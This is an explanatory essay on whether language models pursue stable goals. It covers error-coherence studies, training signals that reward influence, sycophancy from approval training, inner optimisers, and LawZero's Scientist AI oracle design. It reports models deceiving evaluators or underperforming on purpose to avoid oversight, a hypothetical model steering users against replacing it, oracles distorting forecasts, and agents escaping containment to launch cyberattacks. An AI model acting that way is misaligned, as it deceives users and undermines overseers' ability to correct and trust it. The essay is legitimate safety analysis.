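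A low score could mean that the system isn't pursuing the prize, or that it can't tell where the prize is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a simulated ruler that gives noisy readings. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it could build if it always measured that well. If random towers average 15 cm, towers making full use of its abilities would average 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

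The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even when the tasks involved at most five blocks. They took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a longer task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait.

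This trait is closer to diligence than to having a stable aim, and an operator usually wants an oracle to work hard on her question. The score concerns only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure any other goals a model may have acquired in training. A model could score 1 for every user and still have no aim that lasts from one user to the next.

Predictable actions don't always serve a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) examined models in simulated household tasks in which they had no readable goal. GPT-5.6 Sol took an action in 99.7% of its responses when the surroundings suggested an obvious next step, but in only 28.9% when there was an unresolved choice about what to do. An observer could have predicted many of these actions from the scene alone and wrongly concluded that the model was pursuing a goal.

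How consistent an agent's methods are can also differ from how consistently it succeeds. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that each solve about a quarter of their tasks, although one always uses a recognisable approach and another uses widely varying ones. Some systems take nearly the same approach each time they repeat a task but change it from one task to the next.

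### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for stable aims in a model's mistakes. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same mistakes, whereas a "hot mess" makes different ones each time. They use the standard statistical split

error = bias² + variance,

and call variance divided by error the *error-incoherence*. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. An error-incoherence of 0 means that every mistake is systematic, and 1 means that every mistake is random.

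Suppose a pharmacist can ask either of two models whether two drugs are safe to take together. Each answer is yes or no, and both models are wrong 20% of the time. If a model gets a question wrong a fraction w of the time, its error on that question is w, its bias² is w², and its variance is w(1 − w).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Where it goes wrong | 80% of the time on a quarter of questions, never on the rest | 20% of the time on every question |
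| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Bias² | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate if she asks five times and takes the majority | 24% | 6% |

Asking a question five times and taking the most common answer works well with Model B. With Model A the results are slightly worse than asking once, because its most common answer to the hard questions is wrong, and a third of the time all five answers will be wrong. To check Model A, the pharmacist needs a reference book or another source. But if she discovers that it fails mainly on blood thinners, she can stop asking it about them. Model B has no such topic to avoid, and its randomness doesn't help a pharmacist who asks only once.

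Hägele and colleagues measured this split for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Their tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question.

The random share of error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which explains part of this. But when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, errors in the longer half were still more random, though accuracy was nearly the same. Length may be a symptom of incoherent reasoning as much as a cause of it. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

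Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger versions learned the correct destination faster than they learned to keep their steps steady.

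Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with clear correct answers, where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that systematic error could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. A stable unwanted aim seems most likely in that case, and their experiments provide little evidence about it.

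### Later evidence on repeated mistakes

Several later experiments found that models often repeated their errors. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. *MortarBench* attributes most of the errors to false beliefs, but a ratio above 1 could also arise if models guessed at random on the hard questions and knew the answers to the easy ones.

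Guessing is a less likely explanation when a model repeats the same wrong answer. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed tangled paths through an image and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) also found that two smaller models tended to make their first error at a consistent stage of a problem.

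Results from longer computer tasks are mixed. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse, compared with the 50% expected if each result were an independent coin toss. These figures imply an error-incoherence of about 18%, so most of the failures were systematic. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave varying results on the other 16. The testers had chosen a model unreliable enough to show this kind of variation.

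The most recent study, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), had three copies of a model judge the same teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Some teammates are harder to judge than others, which alone made all three copies 3.8 to 11.2 times as likely to be wrong together as they would be if their errors were independent. Copies of the most capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, were wrong together 1.66 times as often as difficulty could explain, while two smaller models showed no such excess. An operator who asks a second copy to check the first may therefore get less protection with a more capable model.

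### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Mazeika and colleagues measure whether a ranking accounts for a model's stated choices, while Hägele and colleagues measure whether a model's mistakes repeat. A model can rank countries in the same order every day and still make random mistakes when it repairs software, so both trends could hold as models grow.

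The results of Mazeika and colleagues conflict more directly with those of Ajayi and colleagues, because both groups study stated preferences over many of the same outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues find that coherence increases with scale, while Ajayi and colleagues find no steady effect. The effect of size alone is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. GPT-5.4 mini may have gained some of its coherence this way. Consistency also varies by topic. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 passed every sequence about life and species but only 47% of those about religion. An average over topics can make a model seem moderately consistent when it is very consistent about some and erratic about others.

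Systematic mistakes also don't show that a model has a goal. A model with a false belief about mortgage rules will give the same wrong answer every time without having any goal about who gets a loan. A system can also pursue an outcome consistently while its behaviour varies, as a strong chess program does when it plays a different game each time and wins them all. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the text of a model's answers varied. A model that gave thirty different objections to being disconnected could score as very incoherent, even though all thirty favoured the same outcome.

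### Why inconsistency is not safety

If a model without a stable aim gives a lethal answer to one in 10,000 questions, and pharmacists ask it a million questions a year, they will receive about 100 lethal answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces random error, but note that this is often impractical when a system acts in the world, because many actions can't be undone. Averaging also doesn't help an operator who acts on the first answer she gets.

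A model may also be consistent only in situations that a test leaves out. For example, it might show no consistent aim in almost all its answers but always steer users away from replacing it. If one question in 1,000 concerns replacement, a random sample of 500 questions has a 61% chance of containing none. Testers can add questions about replacement, but only if they have thought of that aim.

Even a well-chosen question may not show how consistently a model pursues outcomes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable, because a system with an unwanted goal may behave well when that is useful. It cites earlier experiments in which models deceived evaluators or deliberately underperformed, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

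Examining a model's internal activity may help. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical tools, called linear probes, to read the utility of an outcome from this activity. For larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers would still have to change the activity and see whether the model's answers change.

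## Training signals that give a system a stake in outcomes

Tests can miss an aim that appears only in rare situations, so it also helps to look at how developers trained the model. Training changes a model in ways that improve its score. If influencing the world would improve the score, training may teach the model to do so, even if it only outputs answers.

Suppose a ferry company wants an oracle to estimate the probability that Saturday's boat will sell out, and plans to publish the estimate on its website. The company could train the oracle in several ways, which differ in what the oracle could gain by influencing people.

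### Four signals compared

The company could score the oracle's estimates for ten years of past Saturdays. No estimate can change whether the boat sold out on 8 June 2019, so the oracle can improve its score only by estimating more accurately. The same is true when a language model learns to predict the next word of an existing text.

Alternatively, the company could publish each forecast and score it after the boat sails. A high forecast makes people book early, so the forecast now affects the event that decides its score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses this arrangement by drawing arrows from causes to effects. Broadly, a system may gain from influencing something if a path of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. Here, such a path leads from people's bookings to the score. The paper gives the example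 of a respected system whose prediction of a company's bankruptcy scares investors into causing it. The diagrams show only that such an incentive is possible, and the analysis assumes a perfectly rational system.

A third option is to have the manager rate each forecast when she reads it. The score then depends on her opinion, not on Saturday's bookings. An optimistic forecast may earn a higher rating if she is hoping for a full boat, and so may a wrong forecast with a persuasive explanation. More slowly, a system trained on human feedback could also do better by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

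Finally, the company could reward the oracle whenever the boat sells out. The oracle could then earn the reward by suggesting a discount, drafting a misleading notice about the last few seats, or persuading a clerk to enter false bookings for unsold seats.

| Signal | What decides the score | Influence that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to past data | Events that are already over | None |
| Score after a published forecast | Whether the forecast comes true | Making this event, or later ones, easier to predict |
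| Human approval | The rater's opinion | Pleasing, persuading or changing the rater |
| Task completion | Whether the records show a full boat | Anything that fills the boat or alters the records |

Chat assistants learn from a mixture of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes starting with a pre-trained model, training it on examples of ideal responses, and then rewarding it for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts current frontier models with "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards predictions for their effects after deployment. The contrast is fair for rewards based on users' reactions, but not for the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text.

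### How the score changes the model

Even a score computed after the event doesn't always teach a model to influence events. Suppose the boat has a 20% chance of selling out when the website shows 0%, an 80% chance when it shows 100%, and a chance that rises evenly in between. If the oracle reports r, the true chance is q = 0.2 + 0.6r, and the expected squared error is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

A report of 50% makes the true chance 50%, so it is accurate, and its expected penalty is 0.25. A report of 0% or 100% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but its expected penalty is only 0.20 because it makes the outcome easier to predict. An oracle that accounted for its own influence would therefore publish a misleading figure.

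Ordinary gradient training wouldn't teach it to do this. After each sailing, the training program calculates how a slightly different report would have changed the penalty, holding the outcome fixed. The program moves the report up if the boat sold out and down if it didn't. These adjustments balance only when the report matches the true chance, so the oracle settles at 50%, even though that report has the worst expected score.

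Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under certain conditions, this kind of training leads to a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it. But some common methods reward influence. Policy-gradient methods try different answers and reinforce those that score well. Q-learning estimates each possible answer's score. Either could lead the system to favor 0% and 100% over 50% because they score better. A search over training settings could have the same effect if it keeps the settings with the best accumulated score.

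A model can also shape its own data without being rewarded for it. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study "no-regret" algorithms, whose average performance approaches that of the best alternative in hindsight. They prove that when such an algorithm's predictions influence the data, it converges on a state in which its predictions look optimal on the data they helped produce. The ferry company would find its years of 50% forecasts well calibrated, without learning that a different forecast would have changed what happened on those Saturdays.

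### Myopia, and why past data leaves the aim open

Training only on past data removes the reward for influence, but it doesn't determine what the model will do once people read its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, makes this point by comparing policies that would all do equally well in training.

One distinction is whether the model is *myopic*, meaning that it is concerned only with the score of the present answer and not with later questions or events. Three policies could lie behind the ferry company's oracle:

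- It could report its probabilities truthfully. Once its forecasts affect bookings, it publishes 50%.
- It could maximise the expected accuracy of the present answer. This is also myopic, but it publishes 0% or 100%.
- It could maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever receive. This is not myopic. It might give a poor answer today if that led the company to ask more questions, or easier ones, such as whether the nearly empty Tuesday boat will sell out.

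All three policies produce the same figures for the ten years of past Saturdays and earn the same score. The company can't tell them apart by testing them on more past Saturdays, because they differ only when an answer can affect what happens.

Small changes to the third policy also matter. An oracle that minimised its total *in*accuracy would gain by receiving fewer questions, since an unasked question produces no error. An oracle could instead maximise how accurate its forecast turns out to be in hindsight. If it later got a chance to affect Saturday's bookings, it would use that chance to make its earlier forecast come true.

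Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect truthful reporting. All these policies need to estimate the probabilities, but a model that maximises a score must also work out which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, this extra step doesn't change the model's reports in training, because the honest report always scores best. If training favours simpler policies, it should therefore favour the one that reports its estimates directly. The argument is even stronger against maximising total accuracy, because that also requires predicting how each answer affects future questions.

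The simplicity argument gives a reason to expect truthful reporting but doesn't guarantee it, because training penalises errors and the unnecessary calculation causes none. The argument is also weaker for a model that has already learned to choose outputs for their effects, perhaps from earlier task training, because it could easily reuse that ability.

One commenter on the analysis thought that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, answering each question without regard to later ones, and wondered why the alternatives needed so much discussion. The reply was that myopia is more likely than not, but that there is "no gradient pushing towards it" and no current way to guarantee or test for it. Another commenter warned that myopia is easy to lose in practice, because developers often add further training on human feedback. These positions are compatible, since a model could be myopic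 after training on past data and then lose that myopia in the next stage.

Myopia also leaves some risks. A myopic oracle may still distort the event it is predicting, as in the ferry example. It could also cooperate with copies of itself without caring directly about later answers. If it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, it might give a slightly worse answer now to make later questions easier, because copies that reason the same way would be making its present question easier. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that ignores every connection between its prediction and the world, but they think one is unlikely to arise by default and don't know how to make it more likely.

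### The hidden-incentives experiment

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training procedure could make a myopic learner start influencing its own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve the score but the learner acts as though it would not.

In one test, a small program predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. Whenever it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number lost all its randomness in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number but made the next round's problem easier.

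The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the program played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowered the next round's reward by a full point. A program that always cooperated averaged 0 points per round, and one that always defected averaged −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect.

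Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best-performing 20%, and slightly changes the settings of all of them. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance for future performance. This happened because the outer loop compared learners after their earlier moves had taken effect, so those that happened to cooperate were more likely to be copied, even though no individual learner had begun to look ahead. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made the problem worse.

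Even without an outer loop, a Q-learning program that valued only the current reward cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before, and the program wrongly attributed that reward to the current move. Setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards is therefore not enough to make it behave myopically.

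Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. It reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the most frequent comparisons.

It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendations, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users returned more often if they liked the top article. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity.

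The researchers built the possibility of changing users into the simulation and used learners that were tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how often real recommenders change people to make them more predictable. But it shows that developers can accidentally reward influence without changing the score itself. Treutlein and Hudson's analysis supports this, since it also concludes that Q-learning and searches over training settings can bypass the protection that ordinary gradient training offers.

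Selection by results can be simple. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) counts choosing between saved versions of a model based on their errors after deployment as a subtle form of the same feedback. A company that tries two versions on its customers and keeps the more popular one also runs a small outer loop that selects for approval.

### How approval training produces sycophancy

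Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The effect of the ratings alone is unclear, because the changes were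 made together and this is the developer's early assessment, not a controlled experiment.

The checks before launch also missed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company launched it partly because of those users' reactions. If a model has learned to win approval, a test that measures approval will make the problem look like an improvement.

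*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two steps. First, developers use raters' comparisons of pairs of answers to fit a reward model that predicts which answer raters will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

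Suppose that before this training, a model endorses users' false beliefs in 20% of its answers, and that raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. In the standard reward model, endorsing answers then have a predicted reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised form of the second step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the predicted reward and β measures how strongly the developers optimise for it, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With β at 1, the model endorses false beliefs 27% of the time. With β at 5, it does so 65% of the time, although the raters' preference has not changed.

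The raters' preference doesn't always lead to this result. Under light optimisation, the effect depends on the average strength of their preference, measured in log-odds, and not on how many comparisons each side wins. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is blatant. The average then slightly favours correction, and training makes the model a little less sycophantic. A model that already almost never endorses false beliefs also changes little, because training has few such answers to amplify.

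Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher for that question.

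Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but a thumbs-up in ChatGPT does come from the person who asked. They also propose reducing the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model under strong optimisation might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as framing the facts selectively.

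Sycophancy shows that approval training can change what a model says about the world, but not that the model is planning to win approval. A simple habit of agreeing would produce the same answers, much as a biased classifier overreports tumours whatever the doctor does next. To tell planning from habit, researchers would have to test whether the model changes its approach when agreeing stops winning a particular user's approval. Training rewards approval whether it comes from planning or habit, and a model that could predict each rater's reaction would be rated higher than one with a fixed habit.

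### Inner optimisers

A model might also develop an aim that nothing in the training signal rewards, if an inner optimiser (a goal-directed process that nobody specified) forms inside it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats this as an open question even for a predictor whose training never rewards the effects of its answers.

A model asked difficult questions, such as what move a chess champion will make or what a large company will plan, may do best by learning to search for good plans itself. Once it searches for ways to reach a goal, that goal could differ slightly from the one its developers intended. In a well-known toy example, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was usually at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but the goal "reach the end" had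 fitted the training levels just as well as "collect the coin".

The worry with a question-answerer is that it could contain a process that pursues some outcome in the world and answers accurately during training because accurate answers keep developers from changing it. This process would score perfectly in training, so its score would give no reason to remove it.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen in a model trained only on past data. The agent in the game learned by acting and earning rewards, so it already had to pursue something, whereas a model that predicts past events is not rewarded for pursuing an outcome. The simplicity argument also counts against an inner optimiser, which would need a goal, a theory of how its answers affect that goal, and a strategy for hiding it, on top of everything a plain predictor needs to know. A model can search for the champion's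 best move and stop once it has a prediction, as a route planner stops once it has a route.

These reasons make an inner optimiser seem less likely than sycophancy, which a flawed reward encourages. But they depend on what training tends to produce, and training ends well before the model is perfect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* raises the related concern that a model might pass through dangerous, still inaccurate versions before becoming an honest predictor. The possibility of an inner optimiser deserves more weight when developers add task rewards, because pursuing outcomes then raises the score.

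### Imitated aims

A language model could also acquire aims from the people whose writing it learns to predict. To predict the next line of a blackmailer's letter, a model has to represent what the blackmailer wants and how he would try to get it. When a user's question resembles the opening of such a letter, the model may continue as the blackmailer would, even though nobody rewarded it for blackmail.

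A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* agreed that a network trained to imitate something non-myopic is unlikely to be myopic itself. The commenter added that developers would hardly want a myopic network, because much of the imitation's usefulness comes from its ability to plan ahead. An oracle that only estimates how a given plan would turn out may not need this ability, but one that writes plans in the style of an experienced manager probably does.

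A model can imitate an aim without having it. For example, it can predict a liar's next sentence without trying to deceive the person who asked. The people who wrote its training text wanted many incompatible things, and a model that imitates them all has no obvious reason to pursue any one of those things across conversations. Evidence that a mixture of rankings often predicts models' choices better than a single ranking is consistent with this.

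However, conflicting aims cancel out only where people disagree. Most people want to stay alive, to be liked and to keep control of their own affairs, so these motives appear consistently across the training text. A prompt that casts the model as an assistant facing replacement could bring out self-preservation in many separate conversations. Further training can also make one character much more consistent than training on the text alone did, since developers usually want an assistant with the same personality for every user.

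Telling a model to be truthful only partly prevents false answers. A developer might begin every prompt with a request for only true statements, but in ordinary writing such requests are sometimes followed by lies and honest mistakes, and a model that predicts text accurately will reproduce some of both. Developers can reward truthful answers to correct this, but if the reward depends on what raters believe is true, it also gives the model a stake in their approval.

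## The Scientist AI design and its safety argument

A language model can pick up aims from the people whose writing it imitates and from the raters who reward it. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is designing an oracle called the Scientist AI that would avoid both sources. It would treat human writing as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy, and nobody would reward it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues proposed the design in 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues described its components in March 2026, and in July a team led by Bengio published a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

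The motive became more pressing in 2026, after AI agents escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggested that imitation and reward training had both contributed to this behaviour. He expects it to get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

### One sentence through the pipeline

LawZero's software would rewrite statements in the training text as records of who made them and when, which LawZero calls *contextualisation*. For example, a parish council might print a leaflet with the sentence "The water from the Mill Lane well is safe to drink." An ordinary language model trained on the leaflet becomes a little more likely to produce that sentence. LawZero's software would first rewrite it as "The parish council's leaflet stated in May 2024: The water from the Mill Lane well is safe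 to drink." This record would be true even if the water were unsafe.

Most text, even "Hello!", becomes a record that somebody said it, which Bengio's team call a communication act. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are recorded as plain facts. A bacteria count taken straight from a laboratory instrument would qualify, but the laboratory's press release about it would be recorded as a claim.

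If a thousand websites copied the leaflet, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat it. A predictor trained on the records could attribute the repetition to copying and learn almost nothing more about the water. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The July paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

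The next stage trains the predictor, a neural network that starts from random settings, not from an existing language model. It receives the sentence in its plain form, "The water from the Mill Lane well is safe to drink", and estimates the probability that it is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement, x is the context supplied with the question, and D_n is the set of n training records. P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data, and it should favour simple theories of cause and effect.

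To take some invented figures, four in five village wells are safe. A council would print such a leaflet 60% of the time if its well was safe, and 20% of the time if it wasn't, because it might not have tested the water. If nothing else mattered, the posterior would be

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 92%.

The training objective must reach zero only when all the predictor's probabilities equal the posterior. The predictor is "honest" in the narrow sense that it reports its approximation of the posterior regardless of the report's effects. An honest estimate can still be wrong if the data are sparse or misleading.

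A second model, the *explainer*, proposes hidden causes. When it explains the leaflet during training, its possible reasons for the council's claim must always include the claim itself, that the water is safe. The predictor therefore has to give the claim a probability, even though no record states it as a fact.

When a villager later asks about the well, the explainer might propose that slurry from a farm uphill leaked into the groundwater in April. Suppose the predictor gives the leak a 20% chance, and puts the chance of safe water at 40% with a leak and 97% without one. The overall chance of safe water then falls to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.97, or about 86%. The full system would average over several sets of proposed causes. It could also show these causes to the villager, who could then check the slurry tank.

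Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the explainer a generator, say it needn't be trustworthy because the predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. They compare the pair to a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but reliable verifier. The arrangement protects better against bad arguments than against missing ones. If the explainer omits the leak, the predictor can rely only on its own quick estimate.

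Finally, the scaffold decides whether to release the 86%. It also looks for a figure that would still be correct once people had read it. The deployer has named a harmful event H, here an outbreak of illness in the village. The scaffold asks the predictor how probable H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and calculates

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

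counting a negative result as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. With α at 0.5, an answer that raises the chance of an outbreak from 2% to 3% has a Δ of 0.42 and goes out. An answer that raises it from 2% to 4% has a Δ of 0.71, so the villager gets a notice that there is no prediction.

This rule is stricter about rare harms than likely ones, since a rise in the probability of harm from 50% to 60% gives a Δ of only 0.41. It also compares the risk of each answer with the risk of staying silent, so a warning that lowers the risk always passes. However, Bengio's team acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis wherever silence is itself dangerous.

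### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is *consequence-invariant* if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this to the training objective, to every update and to the choice between saved versions. Developers may not:

- reward answers because users liked them or acted on them;
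- penalise answers because they caused harm, or because somebody predicts that they will;
- add the results of the predictor's own answers to the data for the same training run;
- choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, by how accurate each proved after deployment;
- let the simulated effects of an answer adjust that answer during training.

The design forbids penalizing the predictor for harm, because training it to prevent outbreaks would give it an incentive to distort its estimates about wells. The guardrail is responsible for preventing harm instead, and people can inspect its criteria.

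The predictor can still learn about consequences. Developers can train it to answer "What would happen in the village if the system announced 86%?" If people fall ill in August, the next predictor's dataset can include the illnesses as ordinary records. But if the developers drop the first predictor's design because customers disliked its forecasts, they add an outer loop that selects designs by the consequences of their forecasts, even if each training run follows the rules.

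The formal definition is based on symmetry. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss leaves the past unchanged and produces a future as probable as the old one, so an honest predictor has no grounds for treating the two futures differently. Training meets the definition if no such swap changes how it updates the predictor.

Bengio's team illustrate this with a counter that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to a published forecast. To steer the counter towards +10 from any position, a predictor would have to push it up at both −5 and +5. The symmetry between up and down prevents this, because any push up at −5 requires an equal push down at +5. But the predictor could still steer the counter to zero, since both of those pushes move it that way. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse.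 It is also difficult to check from a system's answers whether its training met the definition.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The central theorem of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor before it reaches the posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a limit that the designer sets. At every training step t,

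ν_t{dangerous predictors} ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at that step. For the right side, sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's settings are random, before training begins. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The figures below are invented:

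| Training error | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Increase | Share of training runs ending here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 per billion | 2 per billion | 2 times | 10% |
| Medium | 4 per billion | 400 per billion | 100 times | 60% |
| Low | 2 per billion | 1,000 per billion | 500 times | 30% |

Here R_shell is 4 per billion and C_bad is 500, so the bound is 2,000 per billion, or one in 500,000. The actual risk is the weighted average of the third column, about 540 per billion. The general proof is nearly as simple, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. If C_bad were 250 million, the bound would reach 100% and rule nothing out.

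The theorem gives no figure for either factor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That conclusion holds only if both factors are small enough, and the paper argues informally that they are.

### Whether the two factors are small

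The argument for a tiny R_shell is that the harms in question require many false all-clears that fit together. In an idealised version, a predictor's errors point in a random direction across all the questions it could receive. Take 10,000 questions, of which 100 bear on the harm. On average, those 100 account for 1% of the total squared error. The chance that they account for 10% or more is at most

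exp[−5,000 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99))],

which is less than 10^−313.

Bengio's team give their own example, in which the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming 100 users might require the predictor to wrongly approve 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

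The team say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the calculation treats the errors as independent. One false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band held that belief, R_shell would be at least one in 1,000. Language models do repeat mistakes across related questions, as the tests on mortgage applications showed. The team concede in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that are common among equally accurate predictors.

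The guardrail rule also allows a simpler failure. A half-trained predictor might give the same chance of harm whether or not the chatbot sends a message. Δ would then always be zero, so this single error would let every message pass. Further training should correct it, because the design guarantees that a share of training goes to safety questions, but the bound is meant to hold at every step, including before the correction.

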